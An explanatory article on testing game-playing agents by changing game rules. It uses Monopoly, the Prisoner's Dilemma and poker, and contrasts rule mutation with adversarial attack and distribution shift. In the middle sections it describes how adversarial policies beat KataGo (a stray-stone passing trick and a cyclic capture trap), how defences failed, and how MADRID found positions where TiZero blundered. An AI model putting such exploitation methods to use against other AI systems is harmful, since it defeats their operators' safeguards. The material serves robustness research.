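# Changing the rules of a game to test the robustness of game-playing agents

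## What is tested when the rules of a game are changed?

A rule-mutation test measures how well a game-playing agent performs when the rules of the game change. The experimenter starts with an agent whose strategy was designed or trained for one game, called the baseline game. The experimenter then changes a payoff, a permitted move or some other rule, and compares the agent's results before and after. The agent may be a few lines of hand-written code, a neural network or a large language model. Experimenters use the test to find out whether a strategy rests on general principles or merely fits the details of the baseline game, since a high score in the baseline game alone can't distinguish the two.

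Monopoly is a simple example. Players throw two dice to move round a board of 40 squares, buy properties they land on, and charge rent to anyone who lands there later. A player who owns every property of one colour may build houses and hotels on them, which raises the rents steeply. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator in which an experimenter can add a third die. Park Place and Boardwalk, the two most expensive properties, form a colour group and lie two squares apart. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk with the next throw, because both dice must show 1. Three dice cannot total less than three, so the chance falls to zero, and the owner of both properties can no longer charge a player two ruinous rents on consecutive throws.

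Kejriwal and Thomas conclude that a colour group earns less under the new rule. A simpler effect also supports this conclusion. With three dice, players circle the board in about four throws instead of six, so they pay fewer rents for each $200 they collect on passing Go. This reduces railroad income too, but railroads stand ten squares apart, and a throw of exactly ten is likelier with three dice (1 in 8) than with two (1 in 12), so a visitor to one railroad more often pays again at the next. A player able to recalculate these returns could shift its money towards railroads. The pre-programmed players in GNOME cannot, and they continue to buy, trade and build as before.

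### Games, strategies and best responses

Saying exactly what an experimenter has changed requires a list of what a game contains. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formal list. A game has a set of players and a history, which is the sequence of all actions so far. For each history, the rules fix who moves next and which actions are legal. Chance, such as dice rolls and card deals, counts as an extra player that acts with known, fixed probabilities. A history is terminal if the game is over. Each player receives rewards, and also observations, which may reveal less than the full history. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) turns much the same list into five functions of a computer program, which return the next state after an action, the legal actions, the player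 to move, the final payoffs and what each player can see.

The rules of a game specify its players, permitted moves, dynamics, information, payoffs and ending, and a rule mutation deliberately changes one or more of these. Adding a third die to Monopoly changes the dynamics. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty* (Baker, 2020) lists other changes to Monopoly, such as letting players build houses without owning the whole colour group (permitted moves), stopping after 100 turns instead of waiting for bankruptcies (ending), or adding incentives for teamwork (payoffs). In poker, dealing one private card face up would change the information players have.

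A strategy, which machine-learning researchers usually call a "policy", specifies what a player does in every situation it can meet. Formally, it assigns a probability to each legal action in each situation, so it can include deliberate randomness. However, a strategy is complete only for the baseline game. If an experimenter adds a new kind of building to Monopoly, an old strategy has no instruction for it, and the program may crash. The experimenter then learns something about the software but little about the quality of play.

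The best response is the strategy that earns the most against given opponents under given rules. A rule change can shift it by altering what a player's own moves earn, what the player loses to opponents' moves, or both. The visible size of the change is a poor guide to its effect on the best response. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of recolouring Boardwalk from blue to lime green, a colour new to the board. Boardwalk and Park Place then each form a separate group, so the owner of either can build immediately without acquiring the other. If the experimenter recolours both properties lime green, they still form a pair, and the old strategy works as well as before.

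### Two baseline games

Much of the evidence comes from two games simpler to score than Monopoly. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, use these baseline payoffs, with A's listed before B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
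|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers are conventionally called the temptation to defect (*T* = 10), the reward for mutual cooperation (*R* = 6), the punishment for mutual defection (*P* = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" (*S* = 0). Because *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 6 each. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds, and each can react to the other's earlier moves. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, add the usual condition 2*R* > *T* + *S*, which holds here (12 > 10) and means that steady cooperation scores more than taking turns to exploit each other.

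Three strategies recur in the literature. Cooperator always cooperates and Defector always defects. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, which used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the same order.

In a match of 100 rounds, the best response depends heavily on the opponent. Against Cooperator, it is to defect in every round, for 1,000 points. Against Tit for Tat, constant defection earns 10 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 109, while constant cooperation earns 600. The best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for 604. In one of their mutations, Kejriwal and colleagues exchange *R* and *P*, so that each player earns 1 point for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. Against Tit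 for Tat, constant defection now earns 604 points and constant cooperation earns 100. Two Tit for Tat players still cooperate with each other in every round, but each earns 100 points instead of 600.

The other game is heads-up (two-player) Texas Hold'em. Each player receives two private "hole" cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up. There are four rounds of betting: one before any shared cards are dealt, one after the first three, and one after each of the remaining two. If neither player folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot according to a fixed ranking, in which a flush beats a straight and a full house beats a flush. A strategy that bets heavily on a pair of aces depends on that ranking, even if the ranking isn't written into it. If the experimenter changes the rules so that fives outrank aces, the strategy will still bet heavily on aces even though they are worth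 less.

### Where a player keeps its knowledge of the rules

People write some game-playing strategies, and algorithms learn others. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for games, a program plays many times and adjusts its numerical settings towards whatever earned more reward. *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) compares learned players with fixed ones modelled on the habits of human tournament players. The learned players won at least 25% more games than the best of the fixed ones. Mixtures are also common. The learned player in GNOME is trained only for some decisions, such as whether to buy a property, and follows hand-written rules for the rest. For a rule-mutation test, the important difference is where a player's knowledge of the rules is stored, because that limits how a rule change can affect its behaviour.

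Hand-written code may contain knowledge of the game explicitly, or that knowledge may stay with the programmer. It stayed with the programmer in the original Tit for Tat, which Knight and colleagues recovered from a surviving file. Axelrod's format gave each program six inputs, including both players' running scores. Anatol Rapoport's program uses only the opponent's last move, which it returns. The payoffs appear nowhere in the code. Rapoport wrote it because he believed that reciprocity scores well in this game, but the code cannot check whether that is still true.

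A programmer can also store the rules as quantities that the agent can revise. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly player that values each position using the current rents, the odds of each dice throw and the number of properties in each colour group. When the player observes a different rent or an extra die, it replaces the old figure, which changes its valuations.

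A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Rents and dice influenced those numbers only through the outcomes of games, and no single weight represents the rent on Boardwalk. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that the reinforcement-learning players built for Monopoly would therefore need retraining after any novelty, even a simple change of rents. They make this argument in favour of their own design and offer no measurement to support it. The claim is probably too general, because a network that receives the current rents among its inputs has at least a chance of responding to them.

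Other players keep the rules in a simulator and search it for good moves. In the system of Lehrach and colleagues, a language model reads a description of the game and records of a few random games, then writes the rules as a Python program. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the records, and the model corrects any errors they expose. A standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses the program to try out many continuations and picks the move that leads to the best results. The system was tested on ten games, four of them invented for the purpose, and in nine it did as well as or better than asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves directly. Replacing the program changes the player's behaviour immediately, without training. But if the rules change and the program is not updated, the search will pick moves that suit the old rules.

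A language model can receive the rules as text, so a researcher can change a rule by editing a sentence. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, every prompt contains the rules and payoffs, the record of earlier rounds, and a request for the next move. But a model also retains what it learned about famous games in training, and this knowledge can conflict with the rules in the prompt. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the payoffs and action names of the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors to find out whether models follow the rules in the prompt or play as they learned to in training.

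These differences complicate the term "zero-shot", which describes a player tested under the new rules without further training or practice. The term covers both a language model with the new payoffs in its prompt and a network given no information about the change. A comparison of their scores has to account for the language model's extra information.

### Origins in SAIL-ON

The systematic use of rule changes to test AI players owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," said Ted Senator, one of its programme managers, in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might become to capture all the opponent's pawns. The announcement launched the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world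 Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which started work in November 2019. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

The funding call, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Under this definition, novelty is relative to a player. Changing the payoffs violates an assumption behind Tit for Tat, even though its code contains no payoffs, because Rapoport chose the strategy with the original payoffs in mind. The definition also covers more than rule changes, since an opponent who abruptly changes style counts as novel even if the rules stay the same. The call criticized researchers for testing their solutions on novelties they had created themselves, and it assigned creating novelties and building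 solutions to separate teams. This arrangement produced GNOME, a simulator in which outside teams' Monopoly players faced changes they had not seen.

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, whose work SAIL-ON also funded, apply the idea to strategies that stay fixed. They tested 30 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies under 20 payoff changes and ten poker strategies under five rule changes to measure robustness "under out-of-distribution rule mutations". By this they mean that the new conditions fall outside what a strategy's training or design assumed. In machine learning, the term usually describes data that come from a different source or mix than the training data, but most of the strategies in this study are short hand-written programs that never had any training data. Lehrach and colleagues use the same label more narrowly, for games that cannot have appeared in a language model's training text.

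### Three questions in one test

A rule change can test whether the old strategy still works, whether the player notices the change, and whether it finds a better strategy. Senator gave a similar list for SAIL-ON, in which an AI system must recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world.

The cleanest way to test whether the old strategy still works on its own is to forbid any revision after the rules change. Kejriwal and colleagues do this, and find that some strategies maintain their performance far better than others. A strategy can also fail by leaving a game unfinished rather than by scoring lower. One GNOME demonstration turned every property except Park Place and Boardwalk green, which left only two colour groups on the board. When different players bought Park Place and Boardwalk, each kept offering to trade for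 the other's property and neither would sell. Players also collected $200 on every lap, so most of these games never ended.

An agent has to notice the change only if nobody announces it. A language model that reads the new payoffs in its prompt has nothing to detect, whereas a Monopoly player facing a loaded die must infer that it is loaded from a run of throws. To find a better strategy, the agent must also be free to revise its play and have some experience of the new game. SAIL-ON let its players adjust from one game to the next but not stop to retrain.

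An agent's success at detecting a rule change may not match its success at winning afterwards. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report separate figures for detection and for games won, from an independent evaluation against three standard opponents. Their player won 76% of games under the ordinary rules. After the hardest changes to the board's layout and colour sets, it correctly reported a change in only 32% of trials but still won 82% of its games. After the hardest changes of another type, which introduced new kinds of property or action, it correctly reported a change in 48% of trials but won only 29% of its games. Some of the undetected layout changes may have made little difference to good play, or the player may have read the new positions off the board and adjusted its valuations without reporting a change.

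## How does this differ from adversarial attack and from distribution shift?

An agent can fail in a new match even though the rules are the same as before. Its opponent may have found a weakness, or may play in a style that the agent never met in training. Researchers study all these failures under the name of robustness, and the formal list of what a game contains helps to tell them apart. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use a version with six parts:

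*G* = (players, states, actions, transitions, payoffs, observations)

The transitions, which are part of the rules, give the probability of each next state after the players act. Playing a match also requires a starting state and a strategy for every other player, which are not part of the rules. A rule mutation changes some part of the rules. Distribution shift and the adversarial tests described below instead change the starting states or the other players.

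Researchers can check whether the rules have changed by using a complete record of a match, including every move, card and dice throw. If each move is still legal under the original rules, leads to the same states with the same probabilities as before, shows the players the same things and earns the same payoffs, the rules have not changed, even if the match looks strange.

| | Rule mutation | Adversarial attack | Distribution shift |
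|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Actions, transitions, payoffs or another part of the game | The opponent's strategy, the starting state or the agent's inputs | Which opponents or starting states occur, or how often |
| **Who chooses it, and why** | An experimenter, usually with no particular agent in mind | An attacker who wants one particular agent to fail | Circumstances, a random generator or an experimenter, without aiming at the agent's weaknesses |
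| **Does the best strategy change?** | Often, but not if the new game is strategically equivalent | The best response to the opponent does; the safest strategy against all opponents does not | It can with new opponents; it need not with new starting states that everyone can see |
| **What the result describes** | Usually an average over the chosen changes | An estimate of the worst case | An average over the new situations |

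### Opponents trained to beat one agent

The best-known adversarial tests of a game player target KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. When it searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program would assume its opponent plays the way it does. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any player. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings.

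An early version of the adversary won by leaving a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but under Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal rule set for computer Go, they stay on the board and deny KataGo the points for that territory. KataGo had trained under these rules, so this was a failure in the baseline game, even though it looks like a dispute about the rules. A later version lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. This "cyclic" attack won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet the same adversary loses to amateurs.

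An adversary's score gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the true best response would do at least as well. A failed attack proves much less, as attempts to repair KataGo showed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version that had practised on positions containing the cyclic trap. The original adversary never beat this version at first, but it won 92% of games after further training that took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. A second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new adversary still beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. A third defence replaced the network with one of a different design, but the cyclic weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training an agent against a copy of itself.

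Adversarial training depends on the game being zero-sum, as Go is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that in other games an adversary rewarded for lowering its victim's score will sabotage the game, even at its own expense. In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, such an adversary defects in every round, giving up most of the points it could have earned by cooperating. Tit for Tat then scores 99, but no strategy could score more than 100 against this adversary, so the low score is due to the hostile partner and shows almost nothing about Tit for Tat.

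### Starting positions chosen to expose mistakes

An attacker can also leave the opponent alone and choose the position from which play starts. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built a program called MADRID that does this in a football simulator. Its target was TiZero, a policy that had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier methods by a large margin. For a starting position θ, the program looks for high regret:

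Regret(θ) = *V*θ(best policy, TiZero) − *V*θ(TiZero, TiZero)

*V*θ(A, B) is the average result for A when it plays B from that position, counting 1 for scoring the next goal and −1 for conceding it. Regret is therefore how much better the best policy would do in TiZero's place. Nobody knows the best policy, so MADRID substitutes 48 snapshots from TiZero's training and three simple bots, which gives a lower bound on regret. It shifts the players and the ball at random and keeps the new position if the estimated regret rises. It does this separately for 160 zones of the pitch to collect many kinds of failure.

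On random positions, TiZero outplayed the policies substituted for it, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID selected, a supposedly weaker policy did better. TiZero passed to teammates who were plainly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. The offside rule had been in force throughout, so these positions showed that TiZero had learned the original rules poorly. Both results come from the same policy under the same rules, which also shows that average performance is a poor predictor of worst-case performance.

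### New levels and new company

The mildest test of generalisation uses new levels from the generator that supplied the training levels, so the distribution does not shift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a test that did shift the distribution. It used CoinRun, a single-player video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

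In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities but pursues something that only coincided with the reward in training. An agent that falls into a pit shows a capability failure instead. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

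CoinRun's payoffs stayed the same throughout, so going to the coin was always the best strategy. If the experimenters had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, they would have changed the rules, and the same agent would have scored well. The two kinds of failure also matter for rule-mutation tests, because an agent can score low under new payoffs either by playing badly or by competently pursuing the old ones.

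In games with several players, the other players can change too. Leibo and colleagues built on this idea in Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios. They call the physical world and its rules the "substrate". Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but are then tested, with no further learning allowed, alongside a "background population" of players they have never met. These unfamiliar players are the minority in some scenarios and the majority in others, where the tested agents have to fit in with existing conventions. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), still assumes that agents already know the substrate, so that a low score reflects the unfamiliar players.

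### One poker game under all three tests

A simplified version of Kuhn poker, a three-card game that researchers often use, shows how the tests can give different results. The deck holds a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player either checks, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold or call by matching the chip. If the second player calls, the higher card wins.

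The second player should always call with the king and never with the jack, so its only open choice is how often to call with the queen. A balanced player calls with the queen one time in three, and a cautious player never does. Their opponents always bet with the king and check with the queen, and differ only in how often they bluff with the jack. The entries below are the second player's average loss per hand, in chips.

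| Test | Balanced player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the opponent never bluffs | 0.056 | 0 |
| Distribution shift: opponents bluff with a third of their jacks | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Adversarial attack: the opponent bluffs with every jack | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Rule mutation: a bet costs half a chip; the opponent never bluffs | 0.028 | 0 |
| Same rule mutation; the opponent bluffs with every jack | 0.139 | 0.250 |

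Bluffing gains nothing against the balanced player in the baseline game. An opponent who bluffs with a jack loses 2 chips against a king. Against a queen, the bluff wins 1 chip two times in three and loses 2 chips otherwise, for an average of zero. Across both cards, the bluff loses an average of 1 chip, the same as checking. No opponent can do better than this, so the balanced player passes the adversarial test perfectly. The cautious player does not, although it looked better in the baseline.

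When a bet costs only half a chip, the same bluff loses two thirds of a chip on average, which is better than checking. An opponent who notices will bluff with every jack and win 0.139 chips per hand. The second player could limit that loss to 0.05 by calling with a queen three times in five. So a strategy with no weakness in the baseline game can have one after the rule changes. But if neither player changes strategy, the second player's loss halves because calling is cheaper, and the experimenter would record an improvement.

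### Guarding against a stated set of errors

Robust Markov games lie between these categories. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) defines such a game as an ordinary one, called the nominal game, together with an uncertainty set containing every version of the transitions and payoffs that might be the true one. A player judges a strategy by its value in the worst of these versions. In a robust equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case value by changing only its own strategy. The approach alters the same parts of a game as a rule mutation, but it measures the worst case, as an adversarial attack does, and fixes the possible changes in advance. Its usual purpose is to protect agents trained in a simulator whose dynamics are slightly wrong.

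*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives each player a radius ρ, the share of probability that can shift from one outcome to another in the worst case. Suppose a set of moves leads with certainty to a state worth 1, and the only other state is worth 0. With ρ = 1/2, a player who plans for the worst case values those moves at 1/2. Small errors justify this caution because, as Wang notes, two nearly identical games can have very different equilibria.

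The protection requires a lot of computation and data. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust equilibrium is in a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm, even for one-shot, two-player, zero-sum games in which only the payoffs are uncertain. Wang therefore aims for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Earlier guarantees for the same model required a number of samples that grew with the number of joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten players with five actions each. The number of samples Wang's algorithm needs depends instead on the number of actions available to the player who has the most, here five, although other terms in the formula are larger.

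Even a wide uncertainty set may not prepare a player for a rule mutation. Suppose every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be wrong by up to 5 points, independently of the others. This set includes the exchange of *R* and *P* described earlier, which moves each of them by exactly 5. But the worst case for any pair of moves is that the player gets 5 points less. Subtracting 5 from every payoff doesn't change how strategies compare, so the robust best responses are the same as the original ones, which are badly wrong against Tit for Tat after the exchange.

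### Novelty, dissimilarity and regret

The SAIL-ON programme needed a definition of novelty that worked across several fields. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on two functions, dissimilarity and regret. Dissimilarity measures how far a state of the world lies from everything in the agent's experience, and the state counts as novel if that distance exceeds a threshold. Regret is the agent's loss minus the loss that the best available action would have caused. The framework applies dissimilarity separately to the world and to what the agent can observe of it, because the world may change in ways the agent cannot observe. It also accounts for whether the agent itself detects anything new.

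Their example is CartPole, a single-player exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the physics without updating the assumptions of a near-optimal program that predicts the effect of each push. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length made the program's predictions wrong but did not reduce its score, because the push it chose was still the right one. They call this a "managed" novelty. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce the score, because it changed which push was right. Once that force exceeds the strength of the pushes, the pole falls whatever the program does.

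That last case is why regret is more informative than a drop in score. If every payoff in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma falls by 5, each player's total falls by 500 points, but no strategy becomes worse relative to the others. In a game with several players, however, the best available action depends on what the opponents do, so the experimenter has to specify their behavior before measuring regret.

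The framework is deliberately broad, so a change in how often familiar things occur can count as a novelty even if nothing new appears. Kejriwal and Thomas draw a narrower contrast between "distributional" novelty, which statistical methods already handle, and "structural" novelty, where observations are few and discrete and a purely quantitative treatment fits badly. They built GNOME for the structural kind. Dice show that the two kinds can be hard to separate. A third die is a new object on the table, but a player notices its effect only as a change in the frequency of each total. A loaded die adds no object. Both change the transitions, so both are rule mutations in the sense used here. Classifying such cases by which of the six parts changes is more reliable than going by how the change looks.

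### Borderline cases

An attacker can also search for the rule change that does the most damage. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to remove legal actions from one player in several small games. In a 40-card version of Leduc poker, a two-round research game, the affected agent lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove. In standard Leduc poker, the adversary's removals did more than twice the damage of random removals that affected equally many situations, so the extra damage came from the targeting.

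Removing an action changes the game, so this is a rule mutation used as an attack. Unusually for a rule, it can depend on the player's hidden card, though an adversary that saw only public information still did more damage than random removal. A uniform rule was much less harmful. In a pursuit game on a grid, forbidding the move "up" everywhere left the agent's score essentially unchanged, because the agent found another way round. Kujur's agents kept training under the restrictions and did not recover, but this is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because only one side lost actions, and even perfect play may score much lower with fewer of them. Measuring regret would separate that unavoidable loss from the agent's failure to adapt.

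A search for the worst rule should probably also search over opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a training method that selects arenas and opponents in pairs. The arena with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret do not necessarily make the worst pair. An experimenter who fixes one opponent and searches only over rules could therefore miss the most damaging combination of rule and opponent.

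The opposite borderline case has no attacker. An agent trains on many rule sets from a generator, such as one that produces card games, and is then tested on new rule sets from the same generator. Each rule set is new, but the distribution is the same. This resembles testing an agent on new CoinRun levels, except that whole games vary instead of levels. The test becomes a rule mutation in the full sense when the experimenter introduces a rule that the generator could not have produced.

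### Is a rule mutation just a distribution shift over games?

One could object that every rule mutation is a distribution shift. If the game opens with a chance move that selects the rules, then the baseline rules have probability 1 in training, and a mutation moves that probability to other rules. This is mathematically sound, and the notation behind MADRID already permits it, since the parameters that hold the footballers' positions could also hold the strength of gravity. Leibo and colleagues supply a similar argument from the other direction. If the background players' strategies are fixed, one can fold them into the transitions and payoffs, which leaves a smaller game for the tested agents. Changing the background players then changes the rules of that smaller game.

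The objection shows that the boundary depends on what one chooses to hold fixed, but it does not make the distinction useless. An average over new situations is informative when somebody knows roughly how often each will occur. Nobody knows this for rule changes such as adding a third die to Monopoly, so an average over them depends on which changes the experimenter chose to include.

Moving the coin and changing the payoffs also differ in what a single strategy can achieve. Going to the coin is best wherever the coin lies, because the agent can see it. Swapping *R* and *P*, however, makes constant defection overtake constant cooperation against Tit for Tat. A fixed strategy that ignores the payoffs can't be the best response in both games. The objection has more force for a player that reads the rules before each match, because that player can see the rules just as the agent can see the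 coin.

### "Mutation testing" in software engineering

In mutation testing, a different method with a similar name, software engineers plant faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, adapted the method to learning agents. Their 11 kinds of fault include adding noise to the rewards during training, failing to register the end of a game, and changing a component of the network. They run healthy and faulty agents in a set of test environments, such as CartPole with a heavier cart. If the scores differ clearly, the environment has "killed" the mutant, which is the faulty agent.

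The altered environment is thus the test, and the altered agent is used to check how good the test is. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived their faults from problems that developers had reported online, and used them to distinguish strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones. A high rate of killed mutants shows that the test scenarios are good at detecting faulty agents, but not how well a healthy agent would cope with new rules.

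## How is a rule-change experiment designed?

An experimenter has to choose a rule to change, check that the change matters, decide how the players will encounter it, and rule out non-strategic explanations of the result. Much of the established practice comes from the SAIL-ON programme's Monopoly tests.

### Choosing what to change

Kejriwal and Thomas sort the changes in GNOME into three categories. An attribute novelty gives a new value to an existing feature, such as a property's colour, price or rent. A class novelty introduces a new kind of object, such as a building other than a house or hotel. Extra dice also count as a class novelty, although the game already has dice. A representation novelty changes how the game is laid out or described, for instance by scrambling the order of the squares on the board.

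One representation novelty stretches each of the two tax squares to five consecutive squares. Two dice average 7, so a player lands on any given square about once in seven laps. At $200 a landing, two tax squares cost a player about $57 a lap. Ten cost about $286, more than the $200 collected for passing Go, so a good player should hold more cash. If the experimenter stretches a property instead, its owner collects rent several times as often, and a good player should pay far more to acquire it. Two changes in the same category can therefore call for opposite responses.

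The SAIL-ON teams shared a finer scheme with eight levels, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) calls the open-world novelty hierarchy. The programme began with objects and left rules, goals and events to its third phase.

| Level | What is new | Example in Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals | Boardwalk changes colour |
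| 2. Agents | The other players | One opponent starts with twice the usual cash |
| 3. Actions | What other players do | Players may choose to stay in jail, for a fee each time they receive rent |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relations between things | An owner must improve every property in a colour group in the same move |
| 5. Interactions | Dealings that affect several players or things | Players can lend each other money |
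| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | Players move only when both dice show the same number |
| 7. Goals | What other players want | One opponent tries to ruin a particular rival instead of trying to win |
| 8. Events | Changes that no player chooses | A property returns to the bank once somebody has paid rent on it |

The examples at levels 3 to 5 come from *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Those at levels 6 and 8 use rules from *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023). The examples at levels 2 and 7 are hypothetical.

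Each level also has easy, medium and hard grades for how difficult a change is to detect and handle. Thai and colleagues explain that for a new action, "easy" means the player can use it at once, and "medium" means the player can learn of it by watching others. A "hard" action works only in special circumstances, so the player may have to experiment to discover it. These grades do not measure how far the change shifts the best response.

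The hierarchy does not rank its levels. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, explain that it is called a hierarchy for historical reasons and report that different groups applied the definitions to different standards. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) acknowledges that some changes fit more than one level, and assigns each to the level that fits best. Molineaux and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by writing a formal test for each level that a computer can apply to a description of the original game and the list of changes.

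Even with precise definitions, the hierarchy covers more than rule mutations. One of its examples of an object novelty doubles the starting speed of some blocks in a version of CartPole, which changes the starting state but no rule. Novelties at levels 2 and 7 can likewise change an opponent without changing any rule. An experimenter who wants to study rule mutations therefore has to check whether each change alters a rule.

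Programmers may find it more practical to sort changes by the part of a move they affect. *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four types: changes to an action's effects, such as a tax on auction bids; changes to its preconditions, such as a ban on houses in one colour group; new entities; and effects that occur automatically in a certain state, such as a different payment for passing Go. An advantage of this scheme is that the types affect play in recognisably different ways. A changed precondition, for example, makes a move that looks legal fail or one that looks illegal succeed.

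### Control changes that leave the best response alone

Some changes alter the numbers or names in a game without altering how anyone should play. Suppose the experimenter replaces every payoff *u* of one player with

*u*′ = α*u* + *c*, where α > 0

If a rule change multiplies every payoff by α and adds a constant *c*, two strategies that earned *x* and *y* on average against given opponents now earn α*x* + *c* and α*y* + *c*. The difference between them becomes α(*x* − *y*). If α is positive, the better strategy is still better, so the best response stays the same. For example, if every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is ten times larger, the best response to Tit for Tat over 100 rounds is still to cooperate until the last round and then defect, though it earns 6,040 points instead of 604. A negative α would reverse the ranking.

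Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studies games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. In these games, the constant added to a player's payoffs can depend on what the opponents do, because the player cannot influence their moves. Tewolde also proves that, among transformations that replace each payoff with some function of that payoff, the only ones that preserve best responses in every game are those that multiply a player's payoffs by a fixed positive number and add such a constant. In a particular game, other changes may also preserve the best responses. For example, in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection remains the best move as long as it earns more than cooperation against either move by the opponent (*T* > *R* and *P* > *S*).

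A payoff change that doesn't affect players' choices in a single round can change them in a repeated game. Suppose player A loses 9 points in every round in which B cooperates. In a single round, this doesn't affect A's choice. But if B plays Tit for Tat for 100 rounds, A's moves determine what B does next. Always cooperating now earns A −300 points instead of 600, while always defecting earns 100 instead of 109, so always defecting becomes the best response. Even adding the same constant to the payoffs in every round preserves incentives only if players cannot affect the number of rounds, because a bonus for each round would otherwise give them a reason to prolong the game.

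Renaming the moves also leaves the game strategically equivalent, as long as each move keeps its payoffs. An experimenter could call the moves "blue" and "green" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and a player who knows the new names should play as before. In Monopoly, the equivalent would be changing the color of both Boardwalk and Park Place to lime green.

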